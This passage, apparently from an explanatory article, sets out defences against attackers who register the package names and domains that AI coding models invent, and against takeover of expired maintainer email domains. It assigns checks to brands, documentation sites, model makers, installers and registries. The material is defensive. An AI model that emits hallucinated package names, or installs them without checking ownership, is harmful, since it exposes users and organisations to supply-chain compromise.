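Companies can themselves register the wrong names that AI is likely to produce, and Unit 42 treats such defensive registrations as harmless. Package names are free, but domains must be renewed every year. If Unit 42's higher count of unregistered domains is right, registering them all would cost each brand roughly $2,700 a year, assuming $10 per domain. If a company later stops paying, others can register the domains, which may by then have more links pointing to them than before. An empty package under an invented name will pass a check that the package exists, so it should display a warning, as npm's placeholders do.

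Documentation owners can prevent more harm for less money. A site that publishes install commands can look up every package and domain in them whenever it updates the page and daily between updates. The check should confirm that the expected owner still holds each name, because a command still works after a stranger takes over a name in it. One correction then protects every later reader of the page, though not the people and agents who use old copies. Most owners of affected sites in the Pandex study would have had little to repair.

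Model makers are best placed to reduce invented package names, since only whoever runs a model can restrict its output as PackMonitor does. They can't keep a real package safe after the model has named it. Only the installing organisation knows which project it meant to use and when it will run the code, so it has to make the final check itself. However, it often can't tell which email address a maintainer's account depends on. The registry can, so the registry has to watch for the expiry of that address's domain. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that attackers take over expired domains connected to package maintainers, according to ITPro's *NCSC urges organizations to shore up supply chain security practices*. The new holder of such a domain may be able to receive the maintainer's email and reset the password for the package.
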